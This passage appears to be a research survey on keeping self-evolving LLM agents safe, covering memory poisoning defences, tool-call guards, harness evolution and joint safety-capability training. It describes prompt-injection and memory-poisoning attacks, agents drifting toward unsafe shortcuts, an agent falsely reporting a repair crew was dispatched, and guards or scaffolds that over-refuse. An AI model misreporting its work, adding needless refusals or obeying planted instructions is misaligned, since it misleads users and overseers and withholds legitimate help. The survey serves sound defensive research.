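This calculation does not include trustworthiness. The value of $r$ depends only on whether the answer was correct, and Cheng and colleagues' instructions for scoring $c$ cover only how the memory affected correctness. Suppose the lesson about skipping the order-review page had entered this version's bank. After ten successful purchases with a contribution score of 0.8, its $Q$ would be 0.91, and it would outrank a more careful lesson that the agent had used less often. Its annotation might contain a warning, but the warning would not lower its rank or remove it from the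 bank.

Trust assessments are used only as advice in the prompt. Each annotation appears under its lesson on a line headed "Trust note". Cheng and colleagues ask the model to treat the memories as hints and to focus on the current problem, but do not tell it what to do if a note is unfavourable. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) places TAME among methods that use trustworthiness as a selection signal. That description fits the filter in the first version, but the later version selects only by task success.

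Another problem with the notes is that the evaluator writes each one while looking at a harmless task, and the method never revises it. A lesson such as "answer every part of the question fully" deserves a favourable note when it comes from a chemistry problem. It becomes risky only when the agent retrieves it for a request like the one about stalking. Shao and colleagues found a similar difficulty in self-training, where correct solutions to ordinary coding problems were enough to make a model less safe. An evaluator that inspects such material one item at a time may find nothing wrong with it.

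Cheng and colleagues asked ten graduate students who had not worked on the project to review 50 agent trajectories. The students judged whether the automatic trust verdict was right and whether the note captured the lesson's uses and risks. On average, they approved 91.7% of the cases. This is some evidence that the notes describe the lessons accurately, but it doesn't show whether agents act on them.

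The ablation of the later version addresses that question more directly. Cheng and colleagues removed the trust annotations, then also removed the contribution scores. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and learned from 1,000 MMLU-Pro exam questions, then from 400 GPQA questions.

| | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy on GPQA | Trustworthiness before learning | After MMLU-Pro | After GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
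| Full TAME | 0.888 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.807 |
| Without trust annotations | 0.884 | 0.630 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Without annotations or contribution scores | 0.878 | 0.620 | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.802 |

The differences are around one point or less in most columns. The trust annotations added 0.7 points of trustworthiness after MMLU-Pro, or about seven of the 946 test cases, and none after GPQA. The contribution scores added slightly more (0.9 and 0.5 points), although they track only task success. This may be because lessons that mislead the agent on exam questions also make it less truthful or less robust, so that no longer using them improves both task performance and trustworthiness. All three variants ended less trustworthy than they started.

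Differences this small may not mean much. In separate tuning runs with Qwen3-32B, Cheng and colleagues varied only the similarity threshold, which determines which memories count as similar. Across the seven values they tried, the trustworthiness score after MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.792 to 0.836, and neighbouring values differed by 1.0 to 2.7 points. A slight change in the threshold moved the score more than removing every trust annotation did, though the annotation test used a different model.

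Both the ranking and the contribution scores also rely on knowing whether each answer was right. In the experiments, the agent received accurate feedback after every task, which is easy to supply for exam questions. A customer service agent would more likely receive satisfaction ratings. If $r$ stood for a high rating, the update rule would steadily raise the value of the lesson "offer a refund", the habit that Shao and colleagues' simulated agent developed. A trust note would then be the only part of TAME's design working against that habit.

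### Comparing memories with one another

Wei and colleagues designed A-MemGuard to defend against attacks in which someone plants misleading records in an agent's memory. They argue that a planted record often looks harmless by itself and does damage only in a particular context. A-MemGuard therefore checks memories when the agent uses them. It retrieves several related memories, works out the line of reasoning each would lead to, and discards those that depart from the consensus. It also turns the failures it detects into lessons, kept in a separate bank that the agent consults before acting.

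The main test used an agent that answers questions about health records. Without a defence, a poisoning attack called AgentPoison succeeded every time. A-MemGuard cut its success at the retrieval stage to about 2% or less, which matches the reduction of over 95% that Wei and colleagues claim. But between 6% and 36% of attacks still led to the harmful outcome, depending on the model and the retrieval method. On ordinary questions, the agent's accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points in two of the four set-ups and barely changed in the other two.

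The consensus works better with more memories to compare. In one set-up, retrieving eight memories instead of two reduced the attack's final success rate from 42% to 4%. The lesson bank mattered most for ordinary work. Removing it lowered accuracy from 64% to 38%, but raised the attack's final success rate by only about four points.

A-MemGuard did less well when Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, compared it with their own defence on newer models. With GPT-5.6-terra, it cut attack success from 26.7% to 13.1%, but the agent's accuracy on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, fell from 50.2% to 38.1%. With Claude Haiku 5.5, attack success fell from 10.9% to 7.1% and recall accuracy from 50.4% to 19.7%. Consensus is probably a poor test for this kind of memory, because a fact mentioned only once in a long conversation, such as a sister's birthday, has no other memory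 to support it.

Misevolution poses a harder problem for the same reason. A-MemGuard relies on most memories being sound and the bad ones standing out. An agent that has drifted over a hundred harmless tasks may have stored mostly shortcuts, in which case the memory that stands out is the one that recommends asking for confirmation. Li and colleagues similarly note that attackers can paraphrase a false claim across many web pages until it becomes the majority view. Wei and colleagues tested planted records and misinformation, so their results do not settle whether consensus can resist drift.

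SAFE-Mem also offers indirect evidence about TAME's decision to annotate memories instead of removing them. It records the source of every stored claim and blocks uses of the claim that the source cannot justify. For example, the agent may report that a web page calls a product approved, but may not treat this as the user's own approval. When Li and colleagues labelled doubtful claims instead of withholding them, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Labels were still much better than no defence, which gave rates of 26.7% and 49.8%. However, the claims in this test came from attackers, and a warning may be less effective at discrediting a lesson from the agent's own successful work.

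### Testing a lesson before storing it

A stricter alternative is to test each lesson before adding it to the memory bank. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) first added free-form lessons to an agent's memory and measured what changed. Many lessons helped on tasks like the one they came from but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad, vaguely worded lessons did the most harm, and narrowing the conditions under which a lesson applies could often remove the harm and keep the benefit. This finding is in tension with TAME's instructions for writing lessons, which call for generalizable patterns and forbid any mention of specific entities.

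In Tang and colleagues' method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, each lesson must include when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect, and how to check the result. If the shopping agent once completed a failed order by resubmitting the form, the candidate lesson might be "if the order page shows an error, resubmit". The method adds the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of test cases.

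- Transfer cases are those in which the lesson should help, such as other shops with unreliable order pages.
- Falsification cases look similar but should expose a lesson that is too broad, such as an error message that appears after the shop has already taken the payment.
- Regression cases are tasks that the agent could already do and should not lose.

Let $\hat G$ be the average gain on the transfer cases, $\hat P_{\text{fail}}$ the share of falsification cases that go wrong, and $\hat D_{\text{reg}}$ the average damage on the regression cases. The agent stores the lesson only if

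$$\hat G \ge \eta, \qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}} \le \delta, \qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}} \le \beta,$$

where developers set the three limits in advance. If a lesson helps but its failures cluster in one identifiable kind of situation, the method narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. Here the revised lesson might apply only when the shop has not yet charged the card. A lesson that fails the second test never enters the bank. The agent also keeps a record of violations for each lesson it has stored and stops retrieving lessons that accumulate too many.

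This gate addresses the weakness in TAME's trust notes because it checks a lesson in situations other than the one that produced it. It can also reject a lesson, as the filter in the first TAME could. Across benchmarks for web use, app use, tool use and long-term memory, Tang and colleagues report that 3.6% of the updates the agent committed were harmful and that 5.0% of falsification tests failed. The agent succeeded on 39.8% of WebArena tasks.

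Testing a lesson only when the agent stores it may not be enough, because a sound lesson can later become outdated or conflict with newer ones. *MemGuard* (2026), a separate system from A-MemGuard, permanently attaches a verifier's judgments to each memory and uses them to decide what the agent retrieves, merges and archives. It outperformed ReasoningBank in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with gains of 5.3 to 7.9 points on WebArena. In a control experiment, verification alone also helped, but less than the full system. These scores measure task success, so they support ongoing memory maintenance as a way to make agents more capable, but they don't show how it affects safety.

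Tang and colleagues' gate has a related limitation. It needs tasks whose results a program or some other external check can verify, and it counts a lesson as harmful if the lesson lowers the score on that check or doesn't have the expected effect. A bug-fixing strategy could therefore pass every bug-fixing test while making the agent more willing to write malware, as SE-Agent's strategies did. To catch that, developers would have to include malware requests among the test cases and count a refusal as the correct result. The gate also takes far more computation than writing a note, because it runs the agent with and without each candidate lesson.

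## The case for a separate safety component that learns

A component that monitors the agent's actions can check each one in context, just before the agent writes the malware or issues the refund, so it does not have to predict which stored lessons will turn out to be dangerous. On this view, developers should leave the task-performing model unchanged and handle safety with a separate component, partly because retraining a large model for each new safety problem is expensive and may damage its other abilities. Developers can update a small external component often and cheaply.

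### What fixed guards cost

The simplest external component is a guard whose rules or weights stay the same after deployment. The rule-based guards in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercept every tool call before it runs. They receive the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments, then allow the call, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

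A guard lowers task utility whenever it stops a harmless action, and some guards do so often. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several models as guards on 1,220 recorded agent steps from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 352 were unsafe. GPT-4o caught all the unsafe steps, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. Qwen3Guard, a model built to moderate text, caught fewer than 2% of the unsafe steps.

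Even a low error rate matters in long tasks, because each step depends on earlier ones. If a guard wrongly stops 5% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a ten-step task has about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of finishing without an interruption. What happens after an interruption is therefore important. Mou and colleagues criticize "detect-and-abort" guards, which end the whole task when they find something suspicious. If an agent is summarizing an inbox and one email contains a planted instruction, such a guard stops the attack but also stops the agent from summarizing the other emails.

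The alternative is to tell the agent what is wrong and let it continue. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) gives a flagged agent the choice of refusing or proposing a safer call. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, such feedback cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised completion of legitimate tasks under attack by about 10%. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares both approaches on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded on 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 70.9% with a guard that gave feedback, and 68.9% with a guard that only rejected calls. The 1.8-point drop with feedback could easily be chance, but the 3.8-point drop without it probably isn't. A fixed guard that gives feedback can therefore protect an agent with little loss in task success.

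Whether a guard's protection justifies the loss in task performance also depends on the model it guards. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, tested CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's plan. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already resisted most attacks, CaMeL reduced success on legitimate tasks from 84.5% to 63.3% and the success rate of hidden instructions from 7.6% to 3.8%. With Kimi-K2.5, it reduced success on legitimate tasks by only two points and the success rate of hidden instructions from 39.0% to 24.8%.

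A fixed guard also doesn't change the memories that led to a bad action, so it may have to block the same action repeatedly. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, adding a guard to ReasoningBank lowered accuracy on several sets of tasks. *SafeHarbor* addresses over-refusal by replacing the guard's static guidelines with a memory. Other researchers go further and let most of the safety system change.

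### Separating memory from its governance

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose putting a layer of checks between an agent and its memory. In their framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), the agent can suggest changes to its memory but cannot make them directly. The layer performs four kinds of check:

- A write gate compares each proposed update $\Delta M$ with a set of protected facts $M_{\text{core}}$ and rejects the update if the two contradict each other.
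- A read gate filters out memories that lack a trusted source or have become stale.
- Access controls limit each user or agent to the memories it has permission to read.
- A reconciliation process periodically corrects the working memory against a log of raw observations that nobody can alter.

Reconciliation addresses errors that build up through repeated summarizing. In Lam and colleagues' example, several rewrites turn a user who likes mildly spicy food into one who loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $T$ rewrites can reach $T\epsilon$. Reconciling every $N$ rewrites limits the accumulated error to about $N\epsilon$, however long the agent runs, plus whatever error reconciliation leaves behind. With 1,000 rewrites and a reconciliation every 50, the limit on accumulated error drops from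 $1{,}000\epsilon$ to about $50\epsilon$. This assumes that the error left behind does not grow over time, which is much of what a developer would want to show.

SSGM is a conceptual design that Lam and colleagues did not test. They offer hypotheses for others to test, including that the checks will limit drift and slow down writing to memory. They also warn that a strict write gate could reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address.

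For misevolution, the write gate has a more basic gap. "Skip the order-review page" contradicts no fact about the world, so the gate would admit it unless someone had already listed the review as a protected requirement. The staleness rule could even remove useful cautions. It gives a memory the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory successfully, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the speed and shape of the decay. With $\eta = 30$ days and $\kappa = 1$, a memory unused for 60 days has a weight of 0.14. An emergency procedure might go unused for far longer and still be correct. SSGM also has no mechanism for learning better checks from the failures it lets through.

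### Learning from a practice set

Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, do have such a mechanism. Safety Harness Evolution (SHE) divides the harness into a system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a safety memory and a tool policy, and revises them by studying the agent's failures. The backbone model stays fixed. In each of 20 rounds, the agent attempts the same 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, both normally and under five kinds of attack. A second model, GPT-5.5, diagnoses each failure, decides which part of the harness was responsible, and proposes a limited edit to that part. If $S$ is the safety score and $U$ the utility score, SHE keeps the edited harness only when

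$$S(\text{new}) > S(\text{old}) \quad \text{and} \quad U(\text{new}) \ge U(\text{old}).$$

Under this rule, every accepted edit raises measured safety on the practice tasks without lowering measured utility. The guarantee does not extend to other tasks, and 15 tasks are a small sample of what an agent might encounter.

One of SHE's learned rules also shows that what it learns depends on how the benchmark defines safety. A user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. The original agent searches for an app and tries to install it. After round 17, the agent recommends apps and leaves the installation to the user, because the benchmark counts installing software on a user's device as unsafe. Another developer might call this over-refusal, since the user asked for a download. SHE would learn the opposite rule just as readily from a benchmark with the opposite scoring.

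EvoSafeHarness searches more widely, building a separate harness for each combination of model and domain, and it can rewrite both the written policy and the code that enforces it. Li and colleagues consider the code essential because a written policy works only if the model follows it. In one test, a hidden instruction changed a user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The harness never detected the instruction, but its code rejected the sale because the user had asked to buy.

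A search like this can find shortcuts, such as refusing everything. Here that scores zero, because the search ranks each harness by utility minus attack success rate. Unlike SHE's rule, this score permits trades, so it improves if a harness loses ten points of utility to prevent eleven points of attacks. Another shortcut is to write rules that fit only the practice tasks. One harness protected personal data by checking for two specific tool names, so a renamed tool would have bypassed the check.

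A reviewing model, the "Criticizer", checks the proposed harness for such rules before testing begins. It receives a description of the domain but none of the practice tasks. Without this review, harnesses scored as well or better on the practice tasks but 9 to 31 points worse on new ones. Reusing a practice set is therefore risky even for a safety component, and good practice scores do not reveal the problem.

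Li and colleagues compared the finished harnesses with fixed defences on new tasks in file management, finance and telecoms. The averages below cover five models. A direct attack is a harmful request from the user, and an indirect attack is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads.

| Defence | Task utility | Success of direct attacks | Success of indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
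| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

EvoSafeHarness offered about as much protection as Progent, which restricts each task to the tools it needs, and kept 23 more points of utility. Some of this advantage comes from tailoring to each model and domain, since Li and colleagues used the rival defences unchanged throughout. EvoSafeHarness still scored 3.3 points lower on utility than the plain agent. On AgentDojo, by contrast, it raised the plain agent's utility from 71.5% to 82.8% and cut attack success from 27.4% to zero. The averages also obscure failures such as the harness for DeepSeek V4-Flash in file management, one of fifteen, which still let 74.3% of direct attacks succeed.

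The search often improved a harness by removing defences. In one telecom harness, a general safety policy lowered utility by ten points and stopped no attack that narrower checks had missed. Broad instructions that add little protection may therefore account for some of the utility lost to safety measures.

### SafeCoEvo and learning during deployment

An agent in use can't attempt the same 15 tasks twenty times. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, designed a system for tasks that arrive one after another. Before task $t$, the safety system may use only

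$$\mathcal{E}_t = \{(\tau_i, f_i)\}_{i=1}^{t-1},$$

the trajectories $\tau$ and feedback $f$ from tasks already completed. What it learns from a task can help only with later ones. If a shopping agent meets a new scam and falls for it, that failure stays in its record, and the lesson counts only if it helps with a subsequent scam. A system that can retry the task could erase the failure from its score.

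The rule prevents the system from learning from a task's outcome in advance, but later tasks can still resemble earlier ones. Over 600 of the 1,024 tasks in the main experiment came from 31 groups of about 20 tasks each, with different attacks. Cheng and colleagues also used a separate validation set of 200 tasks to choose among versions of the retrained guard, an advantage a deployed system would have only if its developers had set such tasks aside.

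SafeCoEvo keeps the task model frozen and changes the safety system around it at two speeds. After every task, a language model called the Evolution Agent reads the trajectory and feedback and may update any of five written components.

| Component | Contents | Grounds for changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | General principles for making decisions | A problem that affects many kinds of task |
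| Validated memory | Short lessons confirmed by feedback | A reusable lesson from a failure |
| Safety skills | Step-by-step procedures | A missing or faulty method; a new skill needs three separate failures |
| Permission policy | Lessons about what a user has authorized | An action beyond the user's request |
| Guard policy | Advice on interpreting the guard's verdicts | Repeated misreading of those verdicts |

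The Evolution Agent's instructions tell it to change nothing if the evidence is weak, and otherwise to prefer adding a short memory over changing the general prompt. Lessons may not name particular tasks or tools, and may not teach the agent to get around the guard.

In a published example, a user reports power outages in the northern part of a city. The agent notes that it does not know which grid serves that area, but sends a maintenance team to one anyway and tries to restore its power. A final check shows that no team is on its way, yet the agent tells the user that one is. The Evolution Agent draws two lessons from this, to resolve ambiguities before changing critical infrastructure and to report what the check showed. Reporting the check accurately makes the agent more honest and more useful. Resolving ambiguities first could delay a repair in a real emergency, so its effect on utility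 depends on how often the agent would have guessed right.

The guard, a small model that judges incoming information, proposed actions and tool results, changes more slowly. SafeCoEvo records each verdict with its context and, once feedback arrives, uses these records to retrain the guard. This gives the guard a more precise signal than the outcome of a whole task, which may have involved many verdicts. Retraining is also meant to teach the guard from experience that would otherwise accumulate as long and conflicting written advice. In the main experiment, retraining happened once, after 512 tasks, and one variant added a second round at the end.

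### Rewarding the guard

Cheng and colleagues explain that the guard should receive its largest penalty for passing a dangerous event and a smaller one for flagging a harmless event, but the values they print do not match this. They list "safe > safe" as +0.5, "safe > unsafe" as −0.5 and "unsafe > safe" as +1.0, with no value for correctly flagging a danger. If the first word is the truth and the second the verdict, the guard receives its largest reward for missing a danger, and if the order is reversed, it receives that reward for flagging something harmless. The +1.0 is therefore probably a misprint.

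Values that fit the explanation would be +0.5 for passing a harmless event, −0.5 for flagging one, −1 for missing a danger and, as an assumption for the missing case, +1 for catching one. Let $p$ be the probability that an event is dangerous. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{flag: } p - 0.5(1-p), \qquad \text{pass: } 0.5(1-p) - p.$$

Flagging is better when $p > 1/3$. If all four rewards had the same size, the threshold would be $1/2$, so the larger rewards and penalties for dangerous events make the guard more cautious. Both penalties are necessary. If harmless events carried no reward or penalty, the guard would do best to flag anything with the slightest risk, and the agent would get little done. If dangerous events carried none, the guard would do best to pass everything. After retraining, the guard caught slightly more of the unsafe cases on two outside benchmarks and wrongly flagged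 slightly more of the safe ones, as the corrected signs would lead us to expect.

The full training objective is to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho R,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)R\right)\right] + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward for a verdict and $\rho$ is the verdict's probability under the updated guard divided by its probability under the previous one. The first term makes rewarded verdicts more likely and penalized ones less likely, and the clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing them. The second penalizes the guard for moving away from its original version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a strength set by $\beta$. The whole scheme depends on correct feedback about which events were dangerous.

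### How separate the component is

SafeCoEvo's written components are text in the task model's prompt, alongside the user's request. They protect the user only if the model follows them, so Li and colleagues' objection to written policies applies to them. Even the permission policy is a file of lessons, with no code to enforce it. The guard is more independent, but Cheng and colleagues' instructions to the Evolution Agent are inconsistent about how much power the guard has. One passage leaves the final decision to the task model, while another lets the guard control what may run.

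SafeCoEvo finished with fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than a version of SHE adapted to the same stream. But SafeCoEvo, SHE and EvoSafeHarness were not tested with an agent that was also building a separate memory for its ordinary work. SafeCoEvo comes closest, because its lessons can concern failed tasks as well as unsafe ones. A harder test would attach SafeCoEvo to an agent such as SE-Agent, which refused far fewer malware requests after storing strategies for fixing bugs. SafeCoEvo would then have to learn quickly enough to offset what the agent was learning, without retraining the task model.

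## The case for training one agent on both goals

SafeCoEvo relies on a frozen model to follow its written lessons. *SafeEvolve* objects to this kind of approach because a weak model may be unable to carry out elaborate instructions, and their influence may fade over a long task. But if only the model is trained and its instructions stay fixed, it gets no guidance on new kinds of failure, and developers can't easily move what it has learned to another model. On this view, one agent should learn safety and ability together, through both its weights and its instructions.

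### A law that states an aim

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the idea its best-known slogan in *Towards AI-45° Law*. They argue that an AI system's capability and safety should grow at the same rate, so that plotting one against the other gives a line at 45 degrees. The "law" is a guiding principle, not an observed regularity. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation from the line and say that safety currently lags far behind capability.

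The angle also depends on the scale chosen for each axis, because capability and safety have no common unit. Rescaling doesn't affect the weaker requirement of a joint gain, which is that both scores rise from the agent's own starting point.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, propose a way to pursue this aim, which they call "safe-by-coevolution". Their model is the immune system, which learns from each infection. A fast filter handles routine threats, a slower model reasons about difficult cases, and a simulated test environment keeps challenging both. They support the proposal with a short proof. Let $A_t$ be the system after $t$ updates and $\mathbb{M}$ the set of systems that count as safe. They assume that

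$$A_{t_0} \in \mathbb{M} \quad\text{and}\quad A_t \in \mathbb{M} \Rightarrow A_{t+1} \in \mathbb{M}.$$

It follows by induction that every version after $t_0$ is safe. The proof is valid, but its second assumption is the point in dispute. SE-Agent, for example, lost many of its refusals by learning from harmless bug fixes. Sun and colleagues also expect systems to meet risks that exceed their safeguards, which would mean that the second assumption sometimes fails. They sensibly propose halting and rebuilding a system when that happens.

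Shanghai AI Laboratory, where the 45-degree principle originated, tried to apply it to a reasoning model. The lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that safety tends to degrade when a model is later trained on complex tasks. The lab therefore trained general ability first, then safety, values and general ability together. It also expected the early gains in ability to help with safety, since a more capable model can better understand instructions and recognize hazards in complicated situations. The finished model scored higher than its base model on both safety and general tests. This schedule relies on safety training coming after the general training, but a self-improving agent's general training never ends.

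### SafeEvolve: editing the harness

SafeEvolve changes both the harness and the weights. In the harness, it can edit the safety prompt and a bank of skills, but not the tools. The skill bank holds general principles, procedures for particular tasks or tools, and fixes for common mistakes.

Each round of editing begins with the model attempting tasks in simulated environments while its weights are frozen. Rule-based checks score every attempt. SafeEvolve sorts the failures by type and passes a summary to another language model, the proposer, which picks one component and suggests a limited edit to it. The old and new harnesses then face the same tasks with the same model. If $J$ is the average reward and $\delta$ a margin set in advance, the new harness can replace the old one only when

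$$J(\text{new}) \ge J(\text{old}) + \delta.$$

A proposed edit must also pass a check for regressions in safety, in success on tasks without an attack, and in execution quality, such as the number of invalid tool calls. Because the edit changes only one component, developers can attribute a difference in scores to it, apart from chance variation. They can also undo it later, since SafeEvolve stores the information needed to reverse every accepted edit.

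The regression check is necessary because $J$ is an average, so a large gain on attacked tasks could hide a loss on clean ones. Under SafeEvolve's detailed rules, the check rejects any edit that introduces successful attacks, but it rejects a loss of task success only if the loss is large. Small losses could therefore add up over many edits. SHE's rule is stricter on this point because it allows no measured loss of utility.

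In one run, SafeEvolve accepted five of ten proposed updates, and its skill bank grew from 26 skills to 47. One new skill came from an agent that had correctly ignored a planted instruction while booking travel, but then kept resubmitting a request that the booking tool had rejected as ambiguous. The skill is to look up the unique identifier and try once more, which is mainly a lesson in competence. In many of the failures that accepted edits made less common, the agent had similarly noticed a planted instruction but then stopped at once, asked for information it didn't need, or run out of turns.

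This is some of the best support for learning the two goals together. Some of the task performance that safety seems to take away is lost because the agent recovers poorly after spotting a danger, and an agent can learn to recover better without becoming less careful. However, after the accepted edits, the agent more often stayed safe but left the task unfinished.

### SafeEvolve: training the model

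A model may fail to identify when a skill in its prompt is relevant or to apply it correctly. SafeEvolve therefore has the model attempt tasks with the improved harness, keeps the attempts that pass the safety and utility checks for their task type, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning for 200 steps. At each step, the model attempts 32 tasks eight times each, and the update makes attempts that scored above the average for their task more likely.

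The reward depends on the type of task. Let $U$ be the score for completing the legitimate task and $S$ the score for staying safe.

$$R = \begin{cases} U & \text{for clean tasks,}\\ S & \text{for harmful requests,}\\ 0.25\,U + 0.5\,S + 0.25\,US & \text{for legitimate tasks with a planted instruction.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a customer asks the shopping agent for a kettle, and a product page contains an instruction for the agent to buy a gift card as well. If $U$ and $S$ can each be 0 or 1, there are four outcomes.

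| What the agent does | $U$ | $S$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the kettle and ignores the text | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Stops without buying anything | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Buys the kettle and the gift card | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Buys only the gift card | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The product $US$ is zero unless the agent both finishes the task and acts safely, so an agent that does only one cannot earn the quarter of the reward that comes from the product. An agent also earns more for finishing the task when it acts safely. Buying the kettle adds 0.50 to the reward of an agent that ignores the planted text, but only 0.25 to the reward of an agent that obeys it. With a plain weighted sum, buying the kettle would add the same amount in both cases.

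Suppose an agent that carries on always buys the kettle and avoids the gift card with probability $q$. Its expected reward is $q + 0.25(1-q)$, compared with 0.5 for stopping, so this reward favours stopping only when $q < 1/3$. An agent could maximize its reward by carrying on even if it expected the attack to succeed 60% of the time. That discourages over-refusal, but it is too permissive if the harm is a large, irreversible payment. Weights of 0.1 for $U$, 0.8 for $S$ and 0.1 for the product would raise the threshold for $q$ to about 0.78.

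Refusing earns no reward on a clean task and full reward on a harmful request, so the agent has to learn to tell them apart. The proportion of each type in the training set therefore acts as an additional weight on safety, even though it does not appear in the formula.

When Qwen3.5-4B trained on the reward without the improved harness, it completed fewer tasks under attack and complied with harmful requests more often. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces, and the skills help it produce attempts that are both safe and useful.

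SafeEvolve's main results come from finishing the harness first and then training the model's weights with the harness fixed, although the paper calls its method "co-evolution". When the skills kept changing during training, both tested models complied with more harmful requests than under the fixed harness, and one almost stopped refusing. These results therefore support improving the harness and the model in sequence. An agent that learns throughout its deployment would need to keep updating both together, which so far works less well.

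### Practice on harder tasks

The tasks an agent trains on can also change as it improves. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. One writes tasks that contain hazards, and the other, the defender, tries to complete them safely. The task writer gets a higher reward when the defender does badly, so the tasks keep getting harder as the defender gets better. With a fixed set of tasks, the defender would eventually have little left to learn.

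A judge model gives the defender +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task, so the total is 2 if it succeeds at both, 0 if it succeeds at one, and −2 if it fails at both. If a request is entirely harmful, a safe refusal earns the full 2.

Unlike SafeEvolve's, this reward treats stopping safely and finishing unsafely as equally good. In the kettle example, carrying on would earn $2q$ on average and stopping would earn 0, so the defender would do better by carrying on no matter how likely it was to buy the gift card. Stopping could earn more on average only if carrying on might also fail to get the kettle. The reward therefore gives the defender a strong reason to learn to work around hazards, but little reason to stop when it can't.

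Harder tasks are not always more useful, because if the defender fails a task the same way every time, comparing its attempts doesn't show what it should do differently. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. They argue that these tasks teach planning and tool use as well as safety, which is plausible because the defender has to complete several steps of real work while dealing with interference.

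The defender improved on separate tests of planning and of combining several tools, but not on a test of calling functions correctly. Half of the starting material for its training was harmless, so ordinary practice could explain some of the improvement. Wang and colleagues compared it with a defender whose task writer never improved, which helps separate the effect of practice from the effect of adapting the tasks. That second defender made about two thirds of the gain in combining tools but almost none of the gain in planning. The claim that adapting the tasks teaches general skills is therefore much stronger for planning than for tool use.

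### Searching for designs with two scores

SafeEvolve and AgentSafeEvo each combine safety and utility into one number, which requires deciding how much weight to give each. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) keeps the two scores separate. It leaves the underlying model unchanged and searches over scaffolds, which are programs that arrange several model calls, for example by having copies of a model debate an answer. The search starts from seven human-written scaffolds. In each generation, a language model writes ten new ones by altering an existing scaffold or combining two, and each new scaffold receives a capability score and a safety score.

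AgentBreeder uses the Pareto frontier, the set of scaffolds that no other scaffold dominates, to choose which ones to build on. One scaffold dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Four of the original scaffolds, tested on reading comprehension and safety, illustrate this.

| Scaffold | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-Diversity | 78.0 | 25.8 |
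| Role Assignment | 75.8 | 18.0 |
| Step-Back Abstraction | 71.4 | 40.8 |
| Debate | 69.9 | 36.4 |

Quality-Diversity dominates Role Assignment, and Step-Back Abstraction dominates Debate. Neither Quality-Diversity nor Step-Back Abstraction dominates the other, so these two form the frontier. Replacing one with the other trades safety against capability. A joint gain means moving to a design that dominates the starting one, as the search did when it found a scaffold scoring 79.0 and 46.4. These scores have error margins of about four to six points, which can make it unclear which designs are on the frontier. Debate, for example, may not be worse than Step-Back Abstraction.

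AgentBreeder groups scaffolds with similar code and takes a frontier from each group, so that one successful family does not crowd out the rest. Rosser and Foerster suggest that scoring safety as well as capability can improve capability, by giving the search a clearer signal about which designs are good. Their evidence is mixed. The search on both scores did better than a search on capability alone in reading comprehension (79.0 against 72.3), but slightly worse on graduate-level science questions (39.2 against 41.2).

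A frontier also includes any design that refuses everything, because no other design can be safer. AgentBreeder's search moved towards such designs, producing a scaffold that scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on a separate test of helpfulness, where the original scaffolds scored about 86%. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could raise their safety scores by apologizing and declining any question outside their domain, and they excluded such scaffolds when picking the best designs.

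In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) address this problem by filtering candidates before they compute the frontier. Their agent proposes several repairs to each of its own failed attempts, and automatic checks score every repair for security, usefulness, avoidance of over-refusal and valid tool use. They discard any repair that falls below a minimum on any of the last three, so a repair that refuses a legitimate task can't be selected for its security score alone. The agent then trains on repairs from the frontier of those that remain.

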